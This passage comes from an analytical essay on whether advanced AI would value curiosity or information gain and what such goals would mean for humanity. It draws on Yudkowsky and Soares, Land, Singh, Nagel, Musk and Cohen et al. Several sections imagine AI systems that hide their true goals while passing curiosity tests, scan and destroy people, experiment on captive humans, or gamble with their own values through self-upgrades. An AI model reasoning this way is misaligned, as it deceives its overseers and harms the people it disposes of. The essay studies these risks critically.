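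Free energy depends less obviously on the agent's model. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an agent that divides one outcome into many must also divide that outcome's probability among them. The agent in the earlier example prefers food and can choose between a dark room and a kitchen. Suppose it learns to distinguish 1,000 meals and prefers them all equally. Each meal then gets a thousandth of the probability the agent had given to food. The table shows each choice's expected free energy in nats, including the reward for information. Lower is better.

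| How the model describes food | Dark room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 4.61 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 meals, and today's meal is a fact to learn | 4.61 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 meals, and today's meal is random noise | 4.61 | 5.58 |

If the agent's model treats the meal as something to learn, the extra information gain cancels the extra surprise. If it treats the meal as noise, the agent stays in the dark because the menu is too varied. As in the frog example, changing the model can change what counts as fact and what counts as noise.

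The result also depends on where the agent's boundary lies. If the boundary is a person's skin, a cold room is a surprise that the person can remove by turning on the heating. If the boundary is the outer wall of the house, the heating is part of the agent, which has to deal with things such as storms. Physics describes both systems equally well and does not determine which one is the agent.

Measures of complexity depend on the level of detail. In full detail, a page of small print takes thousands of bits to describe, while a flag made of 16 large squares, each black or white at random, takes about 16. Blurring both until nothing smaller than the flag's squares is visible turns the page an even grey, which makes the flag the more complex of the two. A mind that valued complexity might therefore replace flags with printed pages once it could see finer detail, and do the reverse if it decided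 that only large patterns mattered.

### Goals about the agent's own observations

An agent could avoid many of these problems by defining its goal over its own observations, the option de Blanc rejects. AIXI has such a goal, since its reward is part of what it observes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general theory of agents whose utility depends on their history of actions and observations, with knowledge-seeking agents as a special case.

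For example, a machine could value each time its camera sends the signal for "paperclip". No discovery in physics would make that goal undefined, but the goal is then about the camera's signals rather than paperclips. If two worlds produce exactly the same signals, the machine is indifferent between them, even if one contains a billion paperclips and the other contains only a screen showing images of paperclips to the camera.

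Knowledge-seeking seems less vulnerable, because an agent can't teach itself anything new with observations it has made up. Someone else could still deceive it. If they replaced the view through its telescope with a detailed, consistent film of galaxies that don't exist, its beliefs could change as much as if the galaxies were real. Its information gain could then be just as large, because the formula measures how much beliefs change, not whether they end up true. If the agent suspected a trick, it would have a reason to investigate, but it would gain nothing extra just because its conclusions were correct.

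Defining goals over observations also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses. De Blanc treats the set of possible sensor readings as fixed and leaves open what should happen when the sensors change. A very capable machine would probably replace its sensors many times. Suppose its only sensor detects whether a light is on, giving at most 1 bit per reading, and it then builds a camera with a million pixels. If only the old sensor counts toward its goal, the camera is useful only for what it reveals about the light. If the camera counts too, the machine has to decide what makes something one of its sensors. A thermometer on a distant planet might qualify, and so might a person who answers its questions. The machine would again have to reinterpret its goal, as it would if the goal were about paperclips.

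### The reversal test

Suppose none of these problems existed, and every agent could calculate information gain in the same way whatever its model. Putting a minus sign in front of the formula would give another goal, to learn as little as possible, which would be just as well defined and would remain so after the same discoveries. The fact that a goal stays defined is therefore not a reason to choose it over its opposite.

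Leike and Hutter use a similar reversal in their work on AIXI. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it, so getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. AIXI therefore has what they call a "twin sister", which plans equally well but tries to minimize reward.

Every proposed value has a twin of this kind. The twin of an agent that seeks empowerment would lock itself in a closet, and the twin of one that seeks complexity would grind mountains into uniform dust. In the case of surprise, serious researchers have already proposed both directions. Nor does an agent have to choose an extreme. It could aim to learn exactly 3 bits a day by giving itself the utility

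−(information gain − 3)²,

and then close its eyes once it had reached its quota. There are infinitely many such formulas, and each stays defined whenever information gain does.

A mind that wanted to avoid learning could still learn enough to plan well, because some learning early on could prevent much more later. An agent that wanted to learn as little as possible over a million years might spend the first ten studying geology and engineering, build a quiet shelter deep underground, and then switch off its sensors. More curious rivals might still outcompete it, but they would win because curiosity is useful, which could happen even if the formula for curiosity were much harder to define.

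## Whether useful curiosity becomes a final value

Curiosity is useful because knowledge improves decisions, and decision theorists can put a number on the improvement. The value of information is the expected improvement in an agent's decisions from learning something before it acts. Suppose a paperclip maker can buy wire from a reliable supplier and make 5 boxes of paperclips, or try a new supplier whose wire is equally likely to yield 12 boxes or none. The new supplier is worth 6 boxes on average, so the machine chooses it. If it could test the new wire first, it would make 12 boxes half the time and otherwise go back to the reliable supplier and make 5, for an average of 8.5. The test is therefore worth 2.5 boxes. In general,

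value of information = E[max U(a, x)] − max E[U(a, x)],

where U(a, x) is the utility of action a when the unknown fact is x, E is an average over the possible facts, and both maximums are over actions. The table shows what happens if the reliable supplier's wire yields more or less.

| Boxes from the reliable supplier | Average without the test | Average with the test | Value of the test | Information gain |
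|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 1 bit |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 bit |
| 9 | 9 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1 bit |

The paperclip maker learns the same fact in every row, but the fact is worthless to it when no result could improve its choice. An agent that wanted information for its own sake would value all five tests equally. It would also value a test that is right only 55 percent of the time, since even that test conveys a little information. If the reliable supplier offers 5 boxes, the paperclip maker would pay nothing for such a test, because it would try the new supplier whatever the result.

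### Choosing to become curious

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could search for unexpected discoveries without enjoying the search. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't imagine, such as treasure found by digging up a patch of ground just because it looks odd. A machine could notice that such searches have succeeded before, estimate how often, and search whenever the average gain exceeds the resources used. If one odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 5,000 boxes of paperclips, digging is worth 5 boxes on average, so the machine would dig if that used resources worth 3 boxes, but not if it used resources worth 10. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is often a poor guide to usefulness, since the mathematics that explains lightning bores many students.

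They then ask whether a machine without curiosity would give itself some. Their example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and which considers rewriting itself to pursue happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be happy and would never want to change back. It still refuses because there would be fewer cubes, which is the same kind of reason Bostrom gives for protecting present goals.

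The same reasoning applies to curiosity. If the machine already investigates whatever is worth investigating, a desire to investigate for its own sake would only add investigations that leave it with fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adopting such a desire to chess grandmasters trying to become sentimentally attached to their pawns. A good player protects a pawn when doing so helps win the game and otherwise gives it up.

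This assumes that the machine can estimate the value of information with little effort. If estimating took more effort than investigating, the machine might do better with a simple impulse to look at anything odd. But it would have reason to adopt the impulse as a habit it could drop, because a permanent desire would remain after it stopped being useful.

The cube argument also applies to an AI that is already curious. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. But an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would judge that change by how much it would learn. It might adopt a better method of seeking knowledge, but it would have the same reason as the cube maker to keep its goal. So the argument shows that machines are unlikely to choose curiosity, and leaves open whether they will have it from the start.

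Useful curiosity can also end. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and can't work out the best recipe in advance. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. When it expected almost no further improvement, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind forever, without caring that a human would be bored.

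Such an agent may need to explore only a little, whereas one that valued novelty for its own sake would never settle on a recipe. Suppose the tastiness of each new recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the machine plans to try n recipes and then repeat the best one. The best of n recipes scores n/(n + 1) on average. A machine that will eat 100 cheesecakes does best to try 13 recipes, and one that will eat a million does best to try 1,413, which is about 0.14 percent of its meals.

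### Goals that nearly every agent finds useful

Some thinkers have argued that agents should come to pursue useful goals for their own sake, whether or not their present goals recommend it. The blogger Roko Mijic proposed that people adopt as final values the things nearly all agents would pursue as means. He called these universal instrumental values, and he thought they made his morality more objective than one based on human tastes.

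Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that no action is useful to every possible mind, since for any action, some possible mind wants only to avoid it. Means that are useful to most minds also become pointless when they serve no further goal. For example, most agents need to travel, so a mind that followed Mijic's proposal might fly spacecraft around with no destination. Mijic thought of creativity as a universal instrumental value but didn't think of travel, which suggests he was selecting the useful goals that humans already like.

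Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that the fact that most agents pursue a goal is a reason to adopt it only for someone who already wants to share their goals. A paperclip maker could agree that creativity helps nearly everyone and still not value it for its own sake. Mijic later accepted most of this criticism and conceded that a preference for universal values is itself a preference that an agent can reject.

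The philosopher Nick Land argues from competition instead. He describes a "will-to-think", a drive to reflect and improve oneself, including one's values. He considers the alternative deliberate stupidity, and thinks agents that choose it will probably lose to agents that don't. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis.

Suppose a paperclip maker can accept an upgrade that would make it far more intelligent but might change its goal. It expects to make 100 boxes of paperclips if it refuses, 1,000 if it accepts and its goal survives, and none if its goal changes. It should accept if its goal has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving. If rivals are upgrading too, and refusing would leave it with only 10 boxes, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

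So Land seems right that competition can push agents to gamble with their own values. But the machine in this example accepts the gamble for the sake of paperclips, and if its goal changes, the new goal need not be intelligence. Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes a position between Land's view and strict orthogonality.

A paperclip maker could also put off making paperclips and use all its resources to become more intelligent until it had beaten its rivals. In the meantime, it might compete just as well as a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake. If the contest never ended, it might never make any paperclips, and an observer could not tell the two machines apart. Land would then have predicted its behaviour correctly, though not its goal.

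### Curiosity as a remedy for an agent's limits

A machine that would never choose to become curious might still come out of a process of selection that way. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by separating what a designer wants an agent to achieve from what the agent finds rewarding. They scored simulated animals by how much they ate in a lifetime, then searched for the built-in reward that led to the highest average score:

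r* = arg max E[F(h)].

Here h is everything an agent with reward r does and experiences in its lifetime, F is the designer's score for that lifetime, and E is an average over the environments the agent might face. The search is for the r that maximizes this average.

The obvious choice is to reward eating. In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could not see it without going there. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty,

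1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The table shows the average results over 200 environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acted at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Birds were best at eating worms when they were rewarded mainly for novelty. An action a bird hadn't taken for ten steps earned it about 0.89 in novelty reward, six times the 0.147 it received for eating a worm. Birds rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because their world model could not keep track of where a hidden worm might be, so they kept expecting food where they had found it before.

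In another experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made being hungry slightly less unpleasant while a box was opening. The agents therefore practised finding and opening boxes when there was nothing to eat, and were ready when food arrived. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

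These are good examples of useful behaviour becoming rewarding in itself. However, novelty was useful for the designers' goal of getting worms eaten, and the birds did not start with that goal and then replace it with novelty. Evolution works similarly when it gives animals a taste for food or sex because these lead to offspring. In both cases, a means to the outcome being selected for becomes an end for the agent, which is different from an agent turning its own means into ends.

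Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. The birds had a poor world model, and the agents with the boxes did not live long enough to learn the best strategy from food alone. Singh and colleagues quote Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by valuing only the number of its descendants, and that valuing things like eating has an advantage only when understanding is incomplete.

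If this is right, advanced minds should need built-in curiosity less than simple ones do, contrary to the expectation that curiosity grows with intelligence. But no physical machine will understand everything, so selection might still favour some curiosity in areas where a machine's calculations are unreliable. Selection also might not favour a love of knowledge. The birds' reward depended on how recently they had done something, not on whether they learned from it, so they could keep collecting it for life by revisiting the same nine squares.

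### Why animals are curious

The best evidence that useful curiosity can become a final goal comes from animals. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) argues that many animals want knowledge for its own sake. Rats that have gone 24 hours without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat. Octopuses handle plastic toys as often when full as when hungry.

Experiments with gambling monkeys come closest to separating curiosity from the value of information. Rhesus monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the result of a gamble. Knowing the result had no strategic use, so an agent that cared only about juice would have given up none. The amount the monkeys gave up was proportional to the information they gained, and it was greatest for gambles near 50–50. Under strict proportionality, a monkey would give up less than half as much juice to learn the result of a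 gamble with a 90 percent chance of success, which carries 0.47 bits, as it would for a 50–50 gamble, which carries 1 bit.

People behave similarly. In another experiment that Nagel describes, researchers left participants alone for four minutes with a box of pens, some of which gave a mild electric shock. On average, participants clicked 1.7 of the pens they knew to be safe, 1.0 of those they knew would shock them, and 4.2 of those that might or might not shock them.

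Nagel uses game-playing programs to explain why evolution would produce this desire. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with rewards based only on winning and losing. The whole board was visible, and games average about 40 moves per side, so it soon received feedback on its play. Its successor MuZero, which also had no curiosity, scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about 4,700. Random actions reach the game's first reward only about once in 500,000 attempts.

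Animals see only part of their surroundings and may need long sequences of actions to find food, so nature is more like the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* than chess. Animals also learn poorly when a reward comes long after the behaviour that earned it. An animal that finds discovery rewarding can learn useful skills before it needs them.

According to Nagel, the brain detects surprise, which usually accompanies a gain in knowledge, and rewards the animal for it. She accepts that surprise can occur without a gain in knowledge, as when an illusion surprises someone and leaves them with a false belief. Most animals have no easy way to produce random events, so they can rarely surprise themselves without learning anything. A machine with a random number generator could do so easily.

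### Copies and recordings

Some of the limits that make curiosity useful to animals may not apply to machines. A young fox can't inherit what its mother learned about hunting, so it has to learn through play, and it has only one lifetime to benefit from what it learns. But developers can copy everything a trained network has learned into a new machine. Copies can also share their experience. If random actions succeed once in 500,000 attempts, a million copies that each try once can expect about two successes, and every copy can learn from them.

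Machines can also learn from people's exploration. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen, whose work Nagel cites, trained a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single recorded demonstration. People have left an enormous record of their experiments, travels and mistakes, and a machine that learned from enough of it might perform well without any drive to explore.

Pooling experience becomes less effective when success requires several unlikely steps. If reaching a second reward were as hard as reaching the first, random play would reach both only once in 250 billion attempts. Recordings don't help much with things nobody has tried, such as an experiment on a new material. But a capable machine could calculate that the experiment was worth running without wanting the result for its own sake.

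The case for a built-in drive is therefore strongest early in training, before a system can make such calculations. Developers might add a reward for curiosity at that stage and remove it later, but the system might keep a desire it had already acquired.

### What training leaves behind

Developers train modern AI systems mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to improve its performance. This shapes the network's behaviour without directly specifying its motives. Two coding agents might both read the relevant documentation before they start work, one because it expects the documentation to help and the other because it likes reading documentation. As long as reading helps, both earn the same reward.

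Training can distinguish an agent that likes reading for its own sake from one that reads only to do its tasks when the two behave differently, and then perhaps only weakly. Suppose one task in 100 includes a fascinating but useless page, and reading it lowers the score for that task from 100 to 99. The agent that likes reading averages 99.99 points per task and the other averages 100, so training puts very little pressure on the first agent to change.

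Yudkowsky and Soares concede in If Anyone Builds It that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded early in training for random exploration might develop its own desires about gathering information. They also imagine an AI that still wants code to use memory elegantly after outgrowing the goal this once served. But they expect any such drives to differ from human curiosity, since many different drives could have earned the same rewards. Training could therefore plausibly make real machines curious, but this gives little reason to expect them all to be curious in the same way.

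Researchers could not tell whether a language model had acquired such a desire by watching it do useful research, or by asking it, since a model can describe a subject as fascinating because people often write that way. An experiment like the one with the monkeys would be more informative. Researchers could give a model points for completing tasks, then let it exchange some of them for answers that could not affect its score; a model that cared only about points would not make the exchange.

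If a model did pay for information, researchers could vary what they sold to test what it valued. A model that valued learning should pay more for the rule behind a number puzzle than for an equally long string of random digits, while one that valued surprise might prefer the digits. The researchers would also have to convince the model that it would never need the information, because training could have taught it that odd facts often turn out to be useful.

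## What these goals would leave for humans

The entrepreneur Elon Musk thinks that if training did produce a very capable machine that wanted knowledge for its own sake, it would be good for people. In 2023 he launched xAI to build a general AI "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Musk's reasoning that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is more interesting than its absence, much as the Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk also preferred making an AI curious to programming in a morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

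### The hopeful case

In an interview broadcast in October 2026, which appeared in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk again made truth-seeking and curiosity the basis of AI safety. He thinks that forcing a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it mad. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to deliver its crew but hide the mission's purpose from them, and resolves the conflict by killing them. He thinks a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable specimen. Musk doubts that people will stay in control, and compares their future position to that of chimpanzees in a reserve.

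In interviews and essays, Schmidhuber has similarly predicted that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilization, at least until they understand them. He expects most of them to then move into space, where there is far more energy and material, and to take more interest in one another than in people. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he calls attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs doomed, because users will give self-improving machines many different goals. He expects competition to decide which goals spread, and the survivors to define "good" in hindsight. That makes his hopeful forecast less secure, since the survivors might be the AIs that devoted the least effort to studying their origins.

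Genewein and colleagues make the most general claim, that an agent that aims to maximize information gain would avoid stagnation, be averse to causing irreversible changes and favour cooperation. They state this in a single sentence and do not derive it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. People are the result of about four billion years of evolution and many thousands of years of culture, and nobody can rerun either. An AI that destroyed people before it understood them would permanently lose information it could have gained by studying them.

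xAI's own record is a poor test of the idea. When the company told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) report in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, writes that xAI's former safety team has left. None of this reveals what a truly curious AI would do, because there is no sign that Grok is one.

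Alexander explains how a company trying to build a curious AI could fail without noticing. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but has actually learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, the easiest way to be sure of those positions is to empty the solar system.

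Even if a company did succeed, four things would have to be true for an AI that wanted only knowledge to leave people alive, free and well:

1. People hold information that it can't get anywhere else.
2. It does not soon learn everything it wants to know from them.
3. Living people are a cheaper source than scans or simulations.
4. Free and healthy people teach it more than experimental subjects would.

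### Information that only people hold

People hold information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as the grammar of Basque, which nobody could work out from the laws of physics. But Musk compares humanity only with having nothing in its place, and an AI could make something else from the same matter. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and whether an AI would replace humans if they weren't.

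One reply is that the AI would already know a good deal about the lizard-people because it designed them, whereas it had no part in human history. That gives people an advantage over anything the AI could build, but beetles and any microbes under the ice of Jupiter's moons would have the same advantage.

The AI might also be interested in the wrong parts of people, because a formula for information gain gives no extra weight to what people find interesting about themselves. In Alexander's deliberately absurd example, an AI finds fingerprints complex and food culture dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds everyone nutrient sludge.

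### How long people would stay interesting

Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. As Alexander points out, once they found out, they went back to other experiments, including ones that measured how long rats would struggle before drowning.

A knowledge-seeking AI could lose interest as it runs out of things to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that an agent whose initial uncertainty has finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain, and it may gain most of that early. Suppose an AI wants to know how often people keep their promises, and at first considers every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If it watches a million people make one promise each, it can expect to learn about 9.4 bits about the rate. Watching the other 7.999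 billion people would add less than 7 bits, for a total of about 15.8.

Defenders can answer that people can't be reduced to a rate, because they keep writing songs, founding religions and changing their minds, so there is always something new to learn about them. That may be true for a human observer, but an AI that had read every song might find the next one fairly easy to predict. Even if it never lost interest completely, it might need only a few million people.

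### Scans and simulations

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, and run mostly crude simulations of them. It would not care whether the simulated people were conscious. Later it would lose interest in the simulations and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

The best reply is that human brains are very efficient, running on about 20 watts each, while a faithful simulation might need far more. But a brain also needs somewhere to live. The Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight per person, so a simulation could use a million times as much power as a brain and still use less. An AI that wanted to keep living people using few resources could also house them in something much smaller than a planet.

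A second reply is that a recording covers only the past. Someone who has been scanned and vaporized will never write the book they would have written next year. An AI could simulate them writing it, though small errors might lead to a different book. That difference may not matter to the AI. A good enough scan would contain any facts about the author that shape the book, and an information-seeking agent may treat the effects of chance, such as which train the author happened to catch, as noise not worth keeping.

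The AI would still need to keep some people alive to check that its simulations were accurate, at least until the simulations no longer had errors.

### Reserves and laboratories

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer and keep the other half for comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that keeping humans happy, healthy and free is not a particularly efficient use of resources for an AI that pursues truths above all else.

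Musk replies with the example of chimpanzee reserves. In a podcast interview in early 2026, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Has Changed His Mission Statement*, he said that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees but have chosen not to. He also said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was going, and so would help it continue. His interviewer objected that people who care about chimpanzees do not try to spread them into space. Another difficulty is that people protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, and people who were merely curious about them have also kept them in laboratories.

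Captive people mostly show how people behave in captivity, so a careful AI would want to watch some who were free. It would also want to run experiments. If lonely people are ill more often, watching them might never settle whether loneliness causes illness or the reverse. Isolating a thousand people chosen at random would show whether loneliness causes illness. Human scientists refuse to do this because they care about the thousand people, but an AI that valued only information would have no such reason to refuse. It would probably keep some people free in a reserve and others in a laboratory, and move them between the two when it had a new question.

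### The price of sparing the Earth

Even if people taught an AI very little, keeping them might take almost none of its resources. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the light.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that a superintelligence would need a reason to give up even a small share of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault, the head of a luxury goods company, does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Offering him something in exchange works only if he can't buy it more cheaply elsewhere. People who hope to trade information for sunlight face the same problem if the AI can get that information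 from a simulation.

His reply is very strong against a paperclip maker, which would lose some paperclips and gain nothing. I think it is weaker against a curious AI, which has at least some interest in people and may have little use for the last small fraction of sunlight. If its knowledge grew as slowly as in the promise example, where doubling the data adds about half a bit, the Earth's share of the sunlight would bring it less than a billionth of a bit, and almost any continuing interest in people would outweigh that.

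But an AI would give up this little by sparing the Earth only if it already had the rest of the Sun's light. An AI that still got all its metal and electricity from the Earth would give up much more by sparing people, and it might decide whether to spare them at that stage. People could also set it back in ways besides the lost sunlight, for instance by building a rival.

### Irreversible experiments

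An agent that values knowledge has a reason not to destroy things it has not studied. Suppose it can learn 5 bits by studying a forest and 3 bits by burning it down. It gets 8 bits if it studies the forest before burning it, but only 3 if it burns it first. It therefore studies the forest first, then burns it once there is nothing else to learn from it. The aversion to irreversible change that Genewein and colleagues expect may therefore only make the agent study things before destroying them. For a stronger aversion, the agent would always have to think that it might have missed something.

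It may also not know which actions are irreversible until it has tried them. Cohen and colleagues prove that one very thorough kind of reward-seeking agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The agent is guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every world a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anything could from the position it has reached.

To earn this guarantee, the agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on some course of action after a thousand attempts, it would fail in a world where one more attempt led to the highest possible reward forever. Now suppose that some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time. Its chance of surviving k attempts is at most

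(1 − ε)ᵏ.

If ε is 1 percent, the agent's chance of surviving is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000. It can avoid destruction only by losing every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the agent cannot rule out any computable world in advance and that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly the highest reward forever. A slightly weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Both versions apply to any event that the agent's history would reveal, not just the agent's own destruction. So an agent that had chances to wipe out humanity would eventually either do so or stop getting them.

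The proof does not carry over directly to an agent that seeks only knowledge. It relies on the possibility of worlds that give the highest reward forever, and an agent with a finite amount to learn can't expect endless information from any world. But two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues review explore in bursts, during which they maximize expected information gain, and the theorems apply to both. A pure knowledge-seeker would at least protect itself to keep learning, but it would protect bystanders only while it could learn from them.

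As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he would never know. An ordinary reward-seeker such as AIXI may likewise decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. The team's design, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. It eventually does at least as well as its mentor. People could therefore have a role as mentors, but a temporary one, since the probability that Mentee hands over control falls toward zero.

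### Sharing knowledge

Cooperation could also give people a lasting role, since an AI loses no knowledge by sharing it and may gain some in return. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) models people and machines that share a stock of knowledge, where one agent's answer can make another's next question easier to answer. But the stock grows only when someone adds a finding that is reusable and not redundant, and it shrinks as old findings become outdated. An AI in this model would benefit from working with people as long as they discovered things it did not already know. If it came to do all kinds of research better than people and with fewer resources, their contributions would mostly be redundant.

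In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that cooperation would arise by itself. They argue that developers usually train agents to treat the world as a fixed, outside source of feedback, although other people and machines respond to what an agent does. The ideal knowledge-seeking agents fit this description rather well, because other people are simply part of the environment in their mathematics.

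### Inquiry without joy

Survival would not be enough if people, or whatever replaced them, had nothing worth living for. Information gain does not depend on whether the learner is delighted, miserable or feels nothing. A universe devoted only to inquiry could therefore have laboratories in every galaxy but no friendships. Nobody knows whether a system can do science without being conscious, but if it can, such a universe could contain no experience at all.

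In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future could lose nearly everything of worth by losing a single part of what humans value. He imagined a mind that felt as if it were making a discovery or helping a friend but did neither. A knowledge-seeking machine might instead make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

A mind driven by curiosity would at least not repeat one excellent experience forever. Yudkowsky warned of that outcome in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) and counted boredom among the most important human values. But human boredom is selective, and most people would tire of measuring grains of sand long before the measurements stopped being informative.

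Some people would accept a successor like this. Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in 2017 that people should see themselves as a small stepping stone on the universe's path toward greater complexity, and be content with that. Musk is more ambivalent. In the interview Gizmodo quotes, he called himself "very pro-human" but also said it would be good for intelligence, "ideally" including human intelligence, to spread into the future. Mowshowitz concludes that Musk would be satisfied with conscious, intelligent AIs even if people did not survive.

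The most persuasive argument for a curiosity-driven successor is that people value knowledge too. If humanity were going to die out anyway, many would rather leave behind a civilization that kept asking questions than a heap of paperclips. This argument gives people a reason to prefer one successor to another, but it doesn't help them decide whether to be succeeded at all. It also assumes that the successor would ask questions people consider worth asking.

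### Each goal at its maximum

The table shows what would probably happen if an AI with enough power pursued each of the proposed values and nothing else.

| What the AI maximizes | What it would probably make or do | What it would probably do with people |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Run random number generators | Use their resources for more generators |
| Information gain | Observe and experiment until little was left to learn | Study them, then keep a sample or a recording |
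| Compression progress | Build devices that reveal a hidden seed | Ignore them or use their resources |
| Low surprise, with expectations learned from experience | Make its surroundings quiet and regular | Make them predictable or remove them |
| Its own empowerment | Gain reliable control over as many outcomes as possible | Keep those who added to its options and disarm the rest |
| Complexity, measured by logical depth | Store the results of very long calculations | Replace them if calculations gave more depth for the same resources |
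| Novelty that it can learn from | Produce things it could not yet predict | Keep them while they still taught it something |

The table has no row for active inference with chosen preferences, because the outcome depends on the preferences. It also has no row for an AI that maximizes people's empowerment, which would need living people, but only because someone had put them in its goal.

Tegmark gives a general reason for the pattern in the last column. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it better by replacing them. His list of definable goals contains one exception, which is to maximize the fraction of all matter that is in the form of human beings. An AI with this goal would make as many people as it could, but it would succeed just as well if they were all permanently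 unconscious.
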